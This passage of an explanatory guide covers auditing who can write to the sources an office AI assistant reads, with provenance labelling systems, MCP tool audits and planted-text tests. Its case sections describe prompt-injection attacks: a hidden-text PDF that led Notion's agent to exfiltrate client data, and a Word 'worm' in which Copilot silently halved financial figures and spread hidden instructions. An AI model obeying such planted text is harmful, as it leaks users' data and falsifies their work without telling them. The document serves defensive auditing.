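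*vCon Generation Provenance* (McCarthy-Howe, 2026) proposes attaching a small record to each summary or machine-made turn in a transcript, describing the model call that produced it. An auditor could then tell a generated summary from one an employee typed. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, an early document in the internet standards process, and expires on 6 December 2026.

Saved memories are probably the hardest to trace, because the requester may never have seen the text that produced them. iTnews describes a flaw that Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, disclosed in June 2026. When a user asked Copilot to summarise a malicious web page, the page could make Copilot save a memory that affected the user's later sessions until someone deleted it. Microsoft has fixed this flaw, but it also found many real attempts by websites to plant lasting recommendations in assistants' memories,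 using links that fill in the prompt when a user clicks. In Microsoft's example, a finance chief clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post and, weeks later, gets biased advice about cloud providers. The memory belongs to the finance chief's account, so checking who owns it would not reveal that it came from the blog.

### The Notion PDF

In September 2025 Notion, which makes a workspace for documents and databases, released version 3.0 with agents that could carry out tasks on their own. A day later, Willison reported in *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents* that Abi Raghuram had found a way to make the agents leak data.

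The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025) describes a test by the security company CodeIntegrity. The researchers made a PDF that looked like a customer feedback report and hid instructions in it as white text on a white background. A user uploaded the file and asked Notion's AI agent for a summary. The agent followed the hidden instructions, collected confidential client data from the workspace, and used its web search tool to send the data to a server the researchers controlled.

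The user uploaded the harmful file, as in PromptArmor's test of Rovo, so an upload record would have listed the victim as the uploader. An auditor who assumed the uploader was the author would have graded the PDF "requester only".

Schneier argued in *Abusing Notion's AI Agent for Data Theft* that no existing agent was secure against such attacks. The agent in the test ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and current models resist planted instructions far better, so the test is weak evidence about how often such a PDF would succeed today. It is much better evidence about custody, because the file is uploaded under the same person's name whichever model reads it.

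In its response on 22 September 2025, Notion said it had improved its detection of planted instructions, including those in attachments, and that users would now have to approve suspicious or model-generated links before an agent opened them. Administrators could also turn off web access for agents. These changes make theft harder but don't record who wrote a PDF. Notion also advises users to be careful when sharing unfamiliar files with an agent.

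An assistant also has to wait for approval before it acts. PromptArmor's *Notion AI* described another leak, possible because Notion AI saved its edits to a document before the user approved them. Notion confirmed a fix in January 2026.

### Text that spread between Word documents

A file from outside can also affect files that employees write later. In July, *Context Collapse, Part 3* (Måløy, 2026) showed that Copilot for Word could copy hidden instructions from a source document into a new one, and that the new document could pass them on again.

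The hidden text was small and white, but Copilot strips formatting before the model reads a document, so the model received it like any other text. It contained instructions to halve every financial figure in a quarterly report, and to copy the hidden text into the new report and conceal it there. According to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*, Copilot did both without telling the user. The user didn't have to attach the harmful file, because Copilot could also find it while searching the user's OneDrive for relevant material.

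Måløy gives the example of an employee who downloads a market analysis containing hidden instructions from a trusted website that someone has compromised. The employee uses it to draft a financial report with Copilot, which copies the instructions into the report, and then shares the report with colleagues. When a colleague drafts another report from that one, the instructions take effect again. They can keep spreading this way even if the market analysis is gone.

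An employee created the financial report and keeps it in an internal folder, so its permissions put it in the class "named colleagues". A colleague created the next report, and its permissions look the same. Both files would look ordinary to an auditor, because their owners, creators and sharing lists wouldn't show that an unknown outsider wrote part of each.

The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* points out that the text doesn't spread by itself, because each step requires someone to draft or edit with Copilot while the infected file is in the context. The size of an outbreak therefore depends on how often people reuse documents. If people use each infected file in m new drafts on average, and the copying works with probability p each time, then

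R = m · p

is the average number of new infected files that each one produces. If R is below 1, the chain eventually dies out, after an average of 1/(1 − R) infected files in total. With three reuses and a 20% chance of copying (both invented), R is 0.6 and the average total is 2.5 files. If the infected file is a template that people use 20 times, it produces four infected documents on average. Joos (2026), in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, notes that using an infected file as a template can trigger the instructions again.

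The false figures can spread further than the hidden instructions, because someone may copy a halved sales figure into a presentation by hand without copying the instructions with it.

Måløy reported the problem to Microsoft on 6 March, and Microsoft confirmed it on 31 March. An editing feature released in early April blocked the original wording, but Måløy got a different version of the attack to work within days. On 14 July Microsoft upgraded the model behind Copilot for Word to GPT-5.5. The next day Måløy reproduced the attack with GPT-5.6, the newest model available. Måløy published on 28 July, 144 days after reporting the problem, and withheld the exact wording because the attack still worked.

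In a statement that TechRadar quotes, Microsoft said, "We have addressed the findings reported by the researcher". It described safeguards at several points and advised customers to treat unknown content with caution and to review what the AI produces. Måløy claims that rewording the instructions gets past the fixes. The two accounts may be compatible if Microsoft meant only the specific examples that Måløy had reported.

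Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in March, so the basic finding doesn't depend on Måløy alone. The July result is harder for others to check without the wording. It may also be out of date. GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse than GPT-6 Astra in Gray Swan's test, so a newer model might refuse to copy the text. A demonstration like this can't show how common such files are in real offices.

Måløy suggested that generated documents should carry metadata listing their source material and the model's edits. According to TechRadar, this wouldn't prevent an infection, but it would let someone trace one afterwards.

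### Labels that stay with a file

*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) introduces Flowsh, a shell that automatically keeps a record of this kind. A shell is a program that runs text commands on a computer, and many agents use one to search files, convert PDFs or process data.

Flowsh runs each command in a sealed-off area and watches what the command takes in. A monitor in the operating system records every file that the command opens, and a proxy identifies every site that it contacts. Flowsh then combines the labels of everything that could have influenced the result. In simplified form:

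label(output) = label(context) ⊔ label(files opened) ⊔ label(sites contacted)

The symbol ⊔ means "combine, keeping every restriction", so one untrusted input makes the output untrusted. This is the union rule for combined text, applied to commands. Flowsh gives the resulting label to every file the command creates or changes.

Flowsh stores the label in the file's extended attributes, a small space that the file system reserves for extra information about a file. The label therefore remains after the command and the conversation end, and after the computer restarts. If an agent summarises an untrusted PDF on Monday and a new session opens the summary on Thursday, that session inherits the label "untrusted". Commands can't remove the label, because Flowsh discards any label that a command tries to write. A file without a label gets a default, which is "untrusted" in Kim and colleagues' example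 configuration.

When a command tries to do something its label doesn't permit, such as changing a protected file or sending confidential data to an outside site, Flowsh holds the action and prompts the user to approve it. Other actions run without a prompt.

Kim and colleagues tested this on 17 office-style tasks involving email, calendars, chat and code, and on 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark. They ran each task three times with GPT-6.2 Sol. Each system they compared had to request approval for any action it couldn't guarantee was safe, and a simulated approver always made the right decision.

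| System | Office tasks completed | Requests per completed office task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Requests per completed Terminal-Bench task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted access | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Standard restrictions | 76.5% | 5.7 | 64.4% | 10.0 |
| Everything from files and commands labelled untrusted and confidential | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |

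Compared with unrestricted access, Flowsh reduced approval requests by a factor of 5.8 on the office tasks and 22.5 on Terminal-Bench, but the share of completed tasks fell by 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points, respectively. Labels probably don't explain most of the Terminal-Bench loss. Flowsh completed 26 fewer runs there, and 21 of its failures happened because it shuts down background programs when a command ends.

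The researchers also ran 19 attack tasks under the harsh assumption that once planted text reached the model, the attacker controlled everything the model produced. With no approver available, Flowsh blocked all 40 attacks that reached the model, while every attack succeeded when access was unrestricted. But without an approver, Flowsh completed only 58.8% of the office tasks, so much of its usefulness depends on having one.

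The real benefit may be smaller because, unlike users, the simulated approver made no mistakes, and the researchers chose suitable labels for the files in each office task. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether Flowsh's information helps people make better decisions. Completed tasks took 17% to 34% longer than with unrestricted access.

Flowsh works in a Linux shell, so it would not have stopped the spread through Copilot for Word. A similar system in Word would have marked the financial report, and then the colleague's report, as untrusted. It might still have saved the false figures without asking for confirmation, since Flowsh lets untrusted text into ordinary working files. But the auditor could have seen the label on both reports.

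An "untrusted" label doesn't identify the author, but Flowsh accepts any labels that it can combine, so a company could label files by class of writer instead. Labels are harder to keep on files that leave the computer. An email attachment normally contains the file's contents without its extended attributes, so the recipient's copy would start with the default label. Each label also covers a whole file, so pasting one sentence from a website into a file marks the whole file as untrusted.

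### Distrusting what the assistant wrote earlier

*Trident* doesn't need to preserve every label between tasks because it treats everything an agent wrote during earlier tasks as untrusted when a new task starts. If an attacker influenced last week's summary, it can't return as trusted this week. Trident also treats every outside source as untrusted unless an administrator has declared otherwise, and nothing that happens during a task can change that default.

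The drawback is that harmless work becomes untrusted too. An agent that wrote a project plan on Monday from the user's own notes would have to treat the plan on Tuesday as if a stranger might have influenced it. Flowsh could keep the plan trusted if the plan still had its label on Tuesday.

Trident can be this cautious because it can keep working when it encounters untrusted text. It uses one model to plan actions without access to untrusted text, another to process that text without being able to act, and a third to write the task's rules from trusted inputs alone. The planner can send the reader only questions with a limited set of answers, such as whether the caterer's email contains an invoice (yes or no) and which of three approved vendors sent it. These questions allow 2 × 3 = 6 combinations of answers, so a malicious email can affect which of the six the planner receives but can't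 add a new bank account to the list.

Trident measures this influence in bits. A question with n possible answers counts as log₂ n bits, and the administrator sets a budget β for a task. A second budget, σ, covers signals such as whether an action succeeded. With everything else held fixed, an attacker can produce at most 2^(β+σ) different sequences of visible behaviour. The researchers proved this limit and checked the proof by computer.

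In a test of 45 tasks that depend on outside content, Trident completed 54% to 74% of them under attack, depending on the model. No attack in the tests succeeded when a person could review actions. The researchers used older models, such as GPT-4.1, because the newest ones resist the standard attacks and would have hidden the effect of the design.

### A rule for items of unknown origin

Most companies have neither system, so the auditor will find files whose origin nobody recorded. A workable rule is to give each item the wider of two classes:

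class(d) = wider of (who can edit d now, who could have written its text before)

If nobody can establish where the text came from, the auditor enters "anyone" for the second part and writes "origin unknown" in the evidence column. The owner's name, the uploader's name and the Author field are not enough to narrow the class. A version history that shows the requester typing the text over several days would be better evidence, as would an original in a known place that matches the copy. If an assistant wrote the file, the origin is unknown unless the auditor has a list of what the assistant read.

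Suppose the product manager at Larkfield has a private folder with five files:

| File | Who can edit it now | Where the text came from | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch ideas | Requester only | Typed by the requester, according to the version history | Requester only |
| Copy of the refund policy | Requester only | Company wiki | Whole organisation |
| Reseller's price list | Requester only | Attachment from a known contact at the reseller | Named outsiders |
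| Summary of this month's tickets | Requester only | Written by the assistant from support tickets | Anyone |
| Market overview | Requester only | Unknown | Anyone |

All five would be graded "requester only" if the auditor considered only permissions. The auditor can keep the folder as a single row only by grading the whole folder "anyone".

### Whether the rule flags too much

One objection is that almost every working folder contains something pasted, downloaded or generated, so "anyone" would appear on nearly every row. *Trident* calls the same problem in software "label creep", where labels become stricter as work goes on until they are too strict to be useful.

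Kim and colleagues' results support the objection in cases where flags interrupt people. Labelling everything as untrusted and confidential led to 9.4 requests per completed Terminal-Bench task, compared with 0.4 for Flowsh. The researchers also cite Anthropic's finding that users of its coding assistant approve about 93% of permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. If a company turned every "origin unknown" into a warning, its employees would soon learn to click through the warnings.

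Adding a row to a register doesn't interrupt anyone, though, and an untrusted label need not prevent work. Even without an approver, Flowsh completed all six runs of office tasks that combined untrusted text with public data. It completed only 6 of 27 runs when the tasks also involved confidential data. The label mainly hindered tasks where an outsider's text could have led to a leak.

The auditor can also keep the register readable by listing current editors and earlier authors in separate columns. A mailbox and a private folder containing one PDF of unknown origin may both have the class "anyone". The mailbox should come first on the auditor's list because a stranger can send another email at any time, but can't add anything to the folder unless the requester brings it in.

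The product manager can easily remove some of the remaining flags by using a folder called "Received" for everything that arrives from elsewhere and having the assistant save its summaries there too. The auditor can then grade that folder "anyone" and look for evidence that the other files are the product manager's own work.

Treating unknown files as the requester's own would produce fewer flags, but it would put the Notion PDF in the register's safest class. The stricter default is better for an audit, as long as the company doesn't turn every flag into a warning.

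## Checking that the audit is complete

Larkfield's register has eight rows, each with evidence for its writer class. But that evidence can't show whether the product manager's assistant also reads a ninth source that nobody thought of.

A source missing from the register is harder to find than a source listed under the wrong class. If the auditor forgets the calendar, the register has no calendar row, so nobody tests whether strangers can send invitations. If the calendar is listed but wrongly classed as "named colleagues", anyone who repeats the check in the evidence column can find the mistake.

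A class that is too wide costs some attention, while a class that is too narrow hides people who can write to the source. No single check deals with everything:

| Check | Missing sources | Wrong classes |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting tools by their descriptions | Finds sources behind tools the auditor knows about | Finds fields that other people can fill in |
| Planted-text test | Confirms a suspected source | Finds a class that is too narrow |
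| Comparing two independent lists | Estimates how many sources both lists missed | No help |
| Random sample of items | No help | Finds text that someone copied in, or limits how common it is |

### Sorting tools by their descriptions

A company with hundreds of tools may want a language model to do the first pass of the audit. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested this on a large scale in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, using the system MCP-SEC. To find tools that an attacker could combine to steal data, they sorted tools into those that fetch outside text, those that read private data, and those that send data out. A tool could belong to more than one group.

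The researchers collected 1,360 public MCP servers with 12,230 tools. For each server, a language model received the name, description and expected inputs of every tool, and wrote a summary, its reasoning and its labels. Three people reviewed the results and settled disagreements by majority vote. A program then typed requests for the flagged tools into Cursor, an AI coding assistant, to test whether each tool worked as described. Where possible, the researchers used web pages they controlled and fake secrets, so that they could recognise the text when it came back. The model judged the transcripts of these live runs, and the reviewers checked its judgements.

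| Stage | Tools |
|---|---|
| Collected | 12,230 |
| Flagged from descriptions | 5,666 |
| Confirmed in live runs | 1,062 |
| Confirmed as fetching outside text | 487 |

The next table compares the model's labels with the reviewers' labels. Precision is the share of the model's labels that the reviewers accepted, and recall is the share of the reviewers' labels that the model also gave.

| What the model judged | Precision | Recall | Reviewers' time per tool |
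|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 85.5% | 98.0% | 21 seconds |
| Transcripts of live runs | 95.1% | 98.8% | 42 seconds |

For outside text alone, precision rose from 86.5% to 95.1%, and recall was 99.2% both times.

A company could review the labels for 200 tools in 70 minutes, at 21 seconds per tool. The live runs would take longer than the 42 seconds per tool in the table, because that figure is an average over all 12,230 tools. If the reviewers spent those 143 hours only on the 5,666 flagged tools, each flagged tool took about 91 seconds.

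The recall figures are probably too high. The reviewers saw the model's summary, reasoning and answer before giving their own answers, so when the model overlooked something, they may have overlooked it too. These shared misses would count as agreement. An auditor can avoid this by labelling a random sample of tools before looking at the model's answers.

The live runs confirmed only 19% of the flagged tools, but the rest aren't necessarily harmless. About 30% of the servers needed access tokens that the researchers couldn't easily get, others needed databases or desktop programs, and several didn't run reliably. A tool that can't sign in to a mailbox during a test can't return any mail, even if it would in an office. The 487 tools are therefore a minimum, and the study probably undercounts workplace connectors, which nearly always need a login.

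### Private data that someone else wrote

Zhao and colleagues give a file reader as an example of a tool that reads private data. That label suits a study of data theft, because theft requires a tool that can read the data. But the file may be a PDF from a customer, and then the same tool also brings in text written by someone other than the user.

The study's labels rarely reflect this. Of the confirmed tools, 406 read private data and 487 fetch outside text, but only 11 do both. The study doesn't count the other 395 private-data tools as sources of other people's text. Some of them may return only what the requester wrote, but others clearly return more than that. When the researchers combined tools for a later experiment, they treated Slack channel history and a list of Microsoft 365 emails as private data, and tools that read a single email as sources of outside text. But a list of emails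 usually includes subject lines, which the senders wrote. The same paper also describes a possible attack in which someone posts in a shared chat channel and an assistant later reads the channel's history.

So between 487 and 882 confirmed tools can return somebody else's text, depending on how many of the 395 belong in both groups. The study's count for mail servers also looks too low. Only 3 of its 54 communication and email servers had a confirmed tool for fetching outside text, while 20 had one for sending data out. Missing logins may explain part of that gap, and the labels the rest.

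Whether text is private and whether other people wrote it are separate questions:

| | Only the requester writes | Other people can write |
|---|---|---|
| Private | Pricing notes the product manager typed | Mailbox, shared drive, private channel |
| Public | The product manager's own blog | Other websites, issues in a public repository |

Mailboxes and shared drives, which are among the sources an office assistant uses most, belong in the top right cell. An auditor who copied MCP-SEC's labels into a register could easily put them in the top left cell instead. It is safer to ask the model two yes-or-no questions about every tool: whether it can return private information, and whether it can return text that someone other than the requester wrote. For a mailbox or shared drive, the second answer should be yes unless there is evidence against it.

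### Looking at each field a tool returns

In a newer study, *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) also found problems with collaboration tools. They judged 177 tools from 20 popular MCP servers by their descriptions alone. Their program is separate from the earlier system, MCPSEC, despite the nearly identical name. They counted a tool as vulnerable if an outsider's text could reach the model in a form able to carry an instruction, whether or not any model would obey it. This is close to what an auditor needs to know.

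The program first lists possible sources of each tool's data, including sources that the description doesn't mention. It then rates each possible route on how much of the original text survives, who could have put that text in the source, whether the output is long enough to hold a sentence, and whether anything filters the text. An auditor can check the same four things by hand.

The program had flagged 94 of the 95 tools that controlled tests confirmed were vulnerable. A simpler agent using the same model, GPT-5.4, found 81. Of the 14 it missed, 12 were for collaboration services such as GitHub, Slack and Notion. The simpler agent had judged each tool as a whole, so it treated merging a code change or looking up a user's profile as a trusted operation. The program considered each field in the result, including the titles of code changes and the biographies in profiles, which other users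 write.

An auditor who skips tools labelled "update" or "create" can miss text written by other people, because these tools may return it too. For example, Slack lets members with the right role edit a group's name and description. If one person has planted text in the description and another uses an assistant to change the name, the tool may return the whole record, including the description. The researchers found this route in the source code but didn't test it live, because it requires a paid workspace and special permissions.

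The program found 94 of the 95 confirmed tools partly because it flagged 143 of the 177 tools. Flagging all 177 would have found all 95. The simpler agent flagged 98, so the program flagged 45 more tools and found 13 more of the confirmed ones. The extra flags are still worthwhile in an audit, where checking another tool takes a few minutes. The program's analysis cost $1.65 per server on average. The researchers don't count the 82 unconfirmed tools as safe, since they couldn't test all of them.

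A tool's description is a poor guide to how much text the tool returns. Reviewers who had not seen the program's ratings judged from the descriptions whether each output could hold free text, and they agreed with the program 86.7% of the time. After reading the source code, they changed many of their answers, and agreement fell to 62.9%. They found the predicted route implausible for 35 of the 143 tools, most often because the tool returned only a value such as an identifier, a count or a status. When the researchers ran the tools, 104 of the 143 could carry outside text to the model.

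For some servers, outsiders can read only the description. Of 18,770 active servers in the official MCP registry, 16% offered a remote service without publishing their code or a package to install. A company that uses one of these servers can still sort the server's tools by description, then test the important ones from its own account.

### Running the tools

MCP-BiFlow, from Hou and colleagues, traces text through a server's code without running it. SandScope, which Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe in *MCP-SandboxScan*, runs the server instead. It puts a unique marker in each file, environment variable (a setting that programs can read) and tool input, calls some of the tools, and searches for the markers in the parts of the output that a model would see. It also recognises markers after simple changes, such as added separators or a common text encoding.

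SandScope found 16 of the 18 expected results in a set of 30 test programs, with no false alarms. Of 100 popular repositories, 91 were available to run, but only 35 of those completed a basic scan. The other 56 didn't build, didn't start or timed out. SandScope then made more thorough calls to 33 of the 35, and markers appeared in the output of 12.

The true share of servers that can pass on such text could be much higher than 12 in 33. SandScope avoids tools that might change or delete something, uses simple made-up inputs, and runs without real accounts or working data. It also can't recognise a marker once a tool has summarised or rewritten the text. Tan and colleagues warn that finding no marker does not prove that no route exists.

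Tools' descriptions often didn't match their behaviour. For 14 of the 33 servers, the descriptions suggested contact with outside services but the scan found none. For four others, the scan found signs of network activity that the descriptions didn't suggest. An auditor who relied on only the descriptions or only the scan would have missed something.

One of the 12 servers returned a marker only because SandScope had put it in the request. The server couldn't find the requested item and repeated the marker in its reply. The same problem can spoil a test of a whole assistant if the requester types the phrase they hope to find.

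### The planted-text test

The planted-text test is a more careful version of the unusual-phrase check. For each source, the auditor invents a different harmless fact containing a unique random tag, such as "The spare projector in room 12 has asset tag HELIO-4471".

1. A second person adds the sentence by the route under test, such as an email, a comment, a ticket or a shared file. Their account should belong to the widest group in the source's writer class.
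2. The auditor waits until any search index has refreshed.
3. The requester starts a new session and asks a question that the sentence answers, without typing the tag: "What is the asset tag of the spare projector in room 12?"
4. The auditor looks for the tag in the answer and for the item in the logs.
5. The second person deletes the sentence. After the next refresh, the requester asks again in a new session, to see whether the index or a saved memory has kept a copy.

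Someone just outside the class can test whether it is too narrow by trying the first step. For Larkfield's roadmap folder, whose class is "named colleagues", this could be an employee from another department. If that employee can add the sentence and the assistant finds it, the class is too narrow.

The test sentence should state a fact rather than give an instruction, because a model may read a planted instruction and refuse to follow it. Zhao and colleagues ran ten combinations of tools ten times each, with instructions planted in the text that the first tool fetched. The text reached the model every time, but the theft it called for succeeded in only 36 of the 100 runs. An auditor relying on the model to obey would have missed the source in the other 64. Newer models resist better, so a test based on obedience would miss even more.

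The answer and the log can disagree, so the auditor should check both:

| Tag in the answer | Item in the log | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The assistant can read the source |
| Yes | No | The text reached the model, but the log is incomplete or the text came by another route |
| No | Yes | The assistant opened the item, so a narrower question may bring out the tag |
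| No | No | Nothing yet |

Microsoft's record for Copilot can include a status showing whether each item was read successfully, and details of any policy that blocked the read. A blocked read is much better evidence than an empty log, because it shows that the assistant tried to open the item and was stopped. For agents made with Copilot Studio, Microsoft says the audit log contains only an identifier for the conversation, so the auditor has to look for the tag in the transcript, which a separate Microsoft product may be able to retrieve. A missing entry proves little in any case, because Copilot's log has had gaps before.

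A hit proves that the text reached the model, because a model can't plausibly guess a random tag. It doesn't always prove which route the text took. For example, the ticket system may email a copy of a ticket comment to the product manager, and the assistant may find the tag in the mailbox. The finding is still valid because the commenter can influence the assistant, but disconnecting the assistant from the ticket system wouldn't fix the problem. The log entry or a second test with email notifications off can show which route the text took.

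A miss has more possible explanations than a low search ranking or an account without access. The index may not have refreshed, or the model may have read the sentence and left it out of the answer. If a question finds the tag in a readable source with probability q, the chance that k independent questions all miss it is

(1 − q)ᵏ

If q were 60%, a value invented for illustration, and the questions were independent, three questions would all miss about 6% of the time. In practice they aren't independent, because one cause can make them all miss. For example, if the index skips attachments, rewording the question won't help, although another tool might still open the attachment.

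A control helps the auditor interpret a miss. The auditor plants a second tagged sentence, in the same style and at the same time, in a source that the assistant certainly reads. If the assistant misses the control too, something is wrong with the test. If it finds the control but misses the first sentence after several differently worded questions, it is less likely to have access to the source being tested. The auditor can then record the date and a result such as "not found in five attempts, control found".

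### Estimating how many sources are missing

The planted-text test works only for sources that someone has thought of. To estimate how many sources have been missed, two people can each list the sources they know of and check how much the lists overlap. For the assistant that Larkfield's support team uses, the auditor lists 18 sources and a colleague lists 15. Twelve sources appear on both lists, so together the two people have found 18 + 15 − 12 = 21 sources.

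The auditor's list contains 12 of the colleague's 15 sources, or 80%. If the colleague's list is a fair sample of all the sources, the auditor's 18 should be about 80% of the total:

N ≈ (18 × 15) / 12 = 22.5

That suggests 22 or 23 sources in all, so one or two are missing from both lists. Ecologists use this method, called the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, to count animals. They mark the ones they catch, release them, and see how many in the next catch have marks.

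The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The lists are independent. If the colleague copied two of the 12 shared entries from the auditor, the honest figures would be 13 sources with 10 shared, and the estimate would rise to 18 × 13 / 10 = 23.4.
- No source is especially hard for both people to notice. Both may remember the mailbox and forget tool descriptions, which makes the estimate too low.
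- Both lists use the same rows. If one person lists "shared drive" and the other lists three folders, they have to agree on the rows before counting.
- Every entry is a real source, and the sources didn't change between the two lists.

The first two assumptions rarely hold exactly, and the likely errors make the total look smaller than it is. The four-way listing procedure can help if one person works from settings and code while the other works from credentials and logs. Even then, a popular source such as the company wiki will probably appear on every list.

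Small counts make the estimate more uncertain. A standard adjustment for small samples gives a total of 22.4, with a standard error of about 1.5, so 25 sources would not be surprising. An estimate close to the number of sources already found is therefore mildly reassuring at best, while a much higher one is a good reason to make a third list.

The calculation doesn't identify the missing sources, but the entries that only one person found can suggest where to look. If the colleague's three extra sources all came from MCP servers on employees' laptops, the auditor should search more laptops.

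### Estimating how much outside text a source holds

A listed source can be misclassified because it contains text that someone pasted or downloaded. Suppose the roadmap folder holds 6,000 files. Its permissions support the class "named colleagues", but nobody can trace the origin of every file. The auditor picks 300 at random, checks where their text came from and finds nothing by an outsider.

If a share p of the files contained outside text, the chance of finding none in n files would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest share that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

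p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 files, p is 0.99%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give a simpler version for samples of more than 30:

upper limit ≈ 3/n

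If none of 300 sampled files contains outside text, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% (3/300) of all the files do. The 95% describes the method. If the share were 1% or more, fewer than one in 20 such samples would contain no outside text.

The auditor must choose the 300 files at random, rather than taking the most recent ones or ones that employees suggest. The formula also treats the files as independent, so the auditor should pick files individually. If the auditor picked 10 subfolders of 30 files each, the files in a subfolder might all come from the same person, and the sample would contain less information than 300 files picked individually.

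The auditor also has to recognise outside text. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the search was whenever a study reports no harmful events. An audit that finds no outside text calls for the same question, because a pasted paragraph can look like a typed one. If the auditor's check detects outside text only 80% of the time, the limit rises from 0.99% to about 1.24%. Any file of unknown origin should count as a possible find, since treating it as clean could hide the outside text that the sample is meant to find.

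One per cent of 6,000 files is 60, and a single planted document can be enough to change an answer. If only three files contained outside text, each would have a 5% chance of being in the sample, and the sample would miss all three about 86% of the time (0.95³). *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel*, a study of liver cancer, similarly notes that a search for rare molecules is expected to find none whether or not they are present.

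A clean sample can therefore show that copying isn't widespread and help the auditor decide what to examine first, but it can't prove that no outsider's text is in the folder. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the auditor would have to check about 3,000 files, half the folder. If the first sample contains even one file with an outsider's text, the auditor should look for others from the same place and give the affected files or subfolder a wider class.

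The 1% also describes the files in the folder, and the assistant retrieves some files more often than others. If it opens one supplier's document every day, that document matters more than 100 files nobody asks about. The auditor can estimate how much of the retrieved text comes from outside by sampling the retrieval log instead of the folder.

### When to repeat the audit

A register describes the assistant on the day of the audit. Some changes affect one row, while others affect the whole list:

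| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| Someone adds a connector, a tool or an MCP server | New rows for everything it can return |
| An MCP server changes its tools or their descriptions | All rows for that server |
| An administrator changes a sharing default or allows guests | Every drive, wiki or channel that uses the setting |
| An outsider joins a group, folder or channel | That row, and every place that programs copy its text to |
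| The company opens a web form, a support address or a channel email address | The store that receives the messages |
| The assistant begins saving files or memories | Rows for the places where it saves them |
| The vendor widens search or adds web access | The whole list |

Some of these changes leave a record. Microsoft logs when an administrator creates a plug-in or updates the organisation's Copilot settings, so the organisation can set an alert for those events. Alerts can miss changes, though. Datadog Security Labs found that documented changes to agents didn't appear in Microsoft's log. For MCP servers, the auditor can save the reply to each tools/list request, compare it with a new one every week, and look again if any name, description or input differs.

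A vendor's changes may leave no entry in the customer's log. When Slack AI began searching files, its customers needed a new row in the register, although none of their administrators had changed a setting. The auditor can watch for this by leaving tagged sentences in places the assistant shouldn't be able to reach, such as the HR drive, and asking the assistant about them each week. If it found one, that would show that its access had widened. The auditor has to keep the question and the tag out of any tickets, chats or register the assistant can read, or it may find the answer there.

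The company also needs a fixed date for the next full audit, because some changes won't trigger any alert. If it repeats the audit every three months and changes happen at random times, an unnoticed change will go unrecorded for about six weeks on average. A company that adds connectors every week should choose a shorter interval. The company can also recheck the weakest rows more often, such as Larkfield's reseller channel, whose class relies on another company's assurance.

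## What to do about sources that others can write to

Larkfield's register has four rows with the class "anyone", and the product manager relies on all of them. Disconnecting these sources would leave the assistant unable to read mail, tickets, public issues or files that other people share. The auditor therefore has to work out which rows could lead to the most harm, and what the company can do about them short of removal.

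### Ranking the rows

How much harm a source's writers can do depends on what else the assistant can reach in the same session. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

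If an assistant reads text that other people can write, has access to private data, and can send data out, a planted instruction could make it look up something private and send it to the attacker. The theft fails if one of these three conditions is missing, but ways to send data out are easy to overlook. Willison counts any tool that can load a web address or an image, and even a link for the user to click, which is how Slack AI could leak a key.

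Other kinds of harm are possible even if the session contains nothing private. An outsider's text can cause a wrong payment if the assistant has a tool that pays invoices, and the text alone can cause a false answer.

Suppose the product manager's assistant can also send email and comment on public GitHub issues. One session can use all eight sources, so the private data and the ways out are the same for every row, and only the writer class separates them. To choose between rows with the same class, the auditor can ask what would remain if the assistant had only that one connector:

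| Row | Writer class | With this connector alone | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Anyone | Private mail, strangers' text and a way to send | 1 |
| Issues in a public repository | Anyone | Strangers' text and a way to post, but no private data | 2 |
| Roadmap folder | Named colleagues | Private data, but no way out | 3 |

The mailbox comes first because it has all three parts of the trifecta by itself. The issues are dangerous only when combined with Larkfield's private sources, so the company can remove most of the risk by keeping the two apart. The roadmap folder comes last because only 23 employees can write to it, although someone who took over one of their accounts could too.

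The ranking can change even if the writer classes don't. If Larkfield gave the assistant a tool for issuing refunds, the support tickets would move up the list, because a customer's false claim could then lead to a refund without anyone at Larkfield reading it.

### Toxic flow analysis

A company with dozens of tools can automate part of this work. In July 2025, Invariant Labs (2025), a research group that Snyk had recently bought, introduced toxic flow analysis. A toxic flow is a sequence of tools that are harmless individually but that an attacker can combine to do damage. The analysis has three steps:

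1. Label each tool. Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* describes four labels: "untrusted content", "private data", "public sink" (a tool that can send information to an attacker) and "destructive" (a tool that can do something irreversible, such as deleting a file or sending money). One tool can have several labels.
2. Build a graph of the order in which the assistant could use the tools. An arrow from the mail reader to the file search, for example, means that the assistant could search files after reading mail.
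3. Flag and score the dangerous paths. A data leak needs an untrusted content tool, a private data tool and a public sink. A destructive flow needs only an untrusted content tool and a destructive one.

Invariant Labs points out that an agent may use any combination of its tools, and 20 tools have 2²⁰, or about a million, possible combinations. The check itself is much simpler if the assistant can call any tool after any other. Let U, P and K be the sets of tools labelled untrusted content, private data and public sink. Then

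a leak is possible if U ≠ ∅, P ≠ ∅ and K ≠ ∅

so one tool in each set is enough. The graph adds information when something restricts the order, such as a rule against sending mail after opening a web page.

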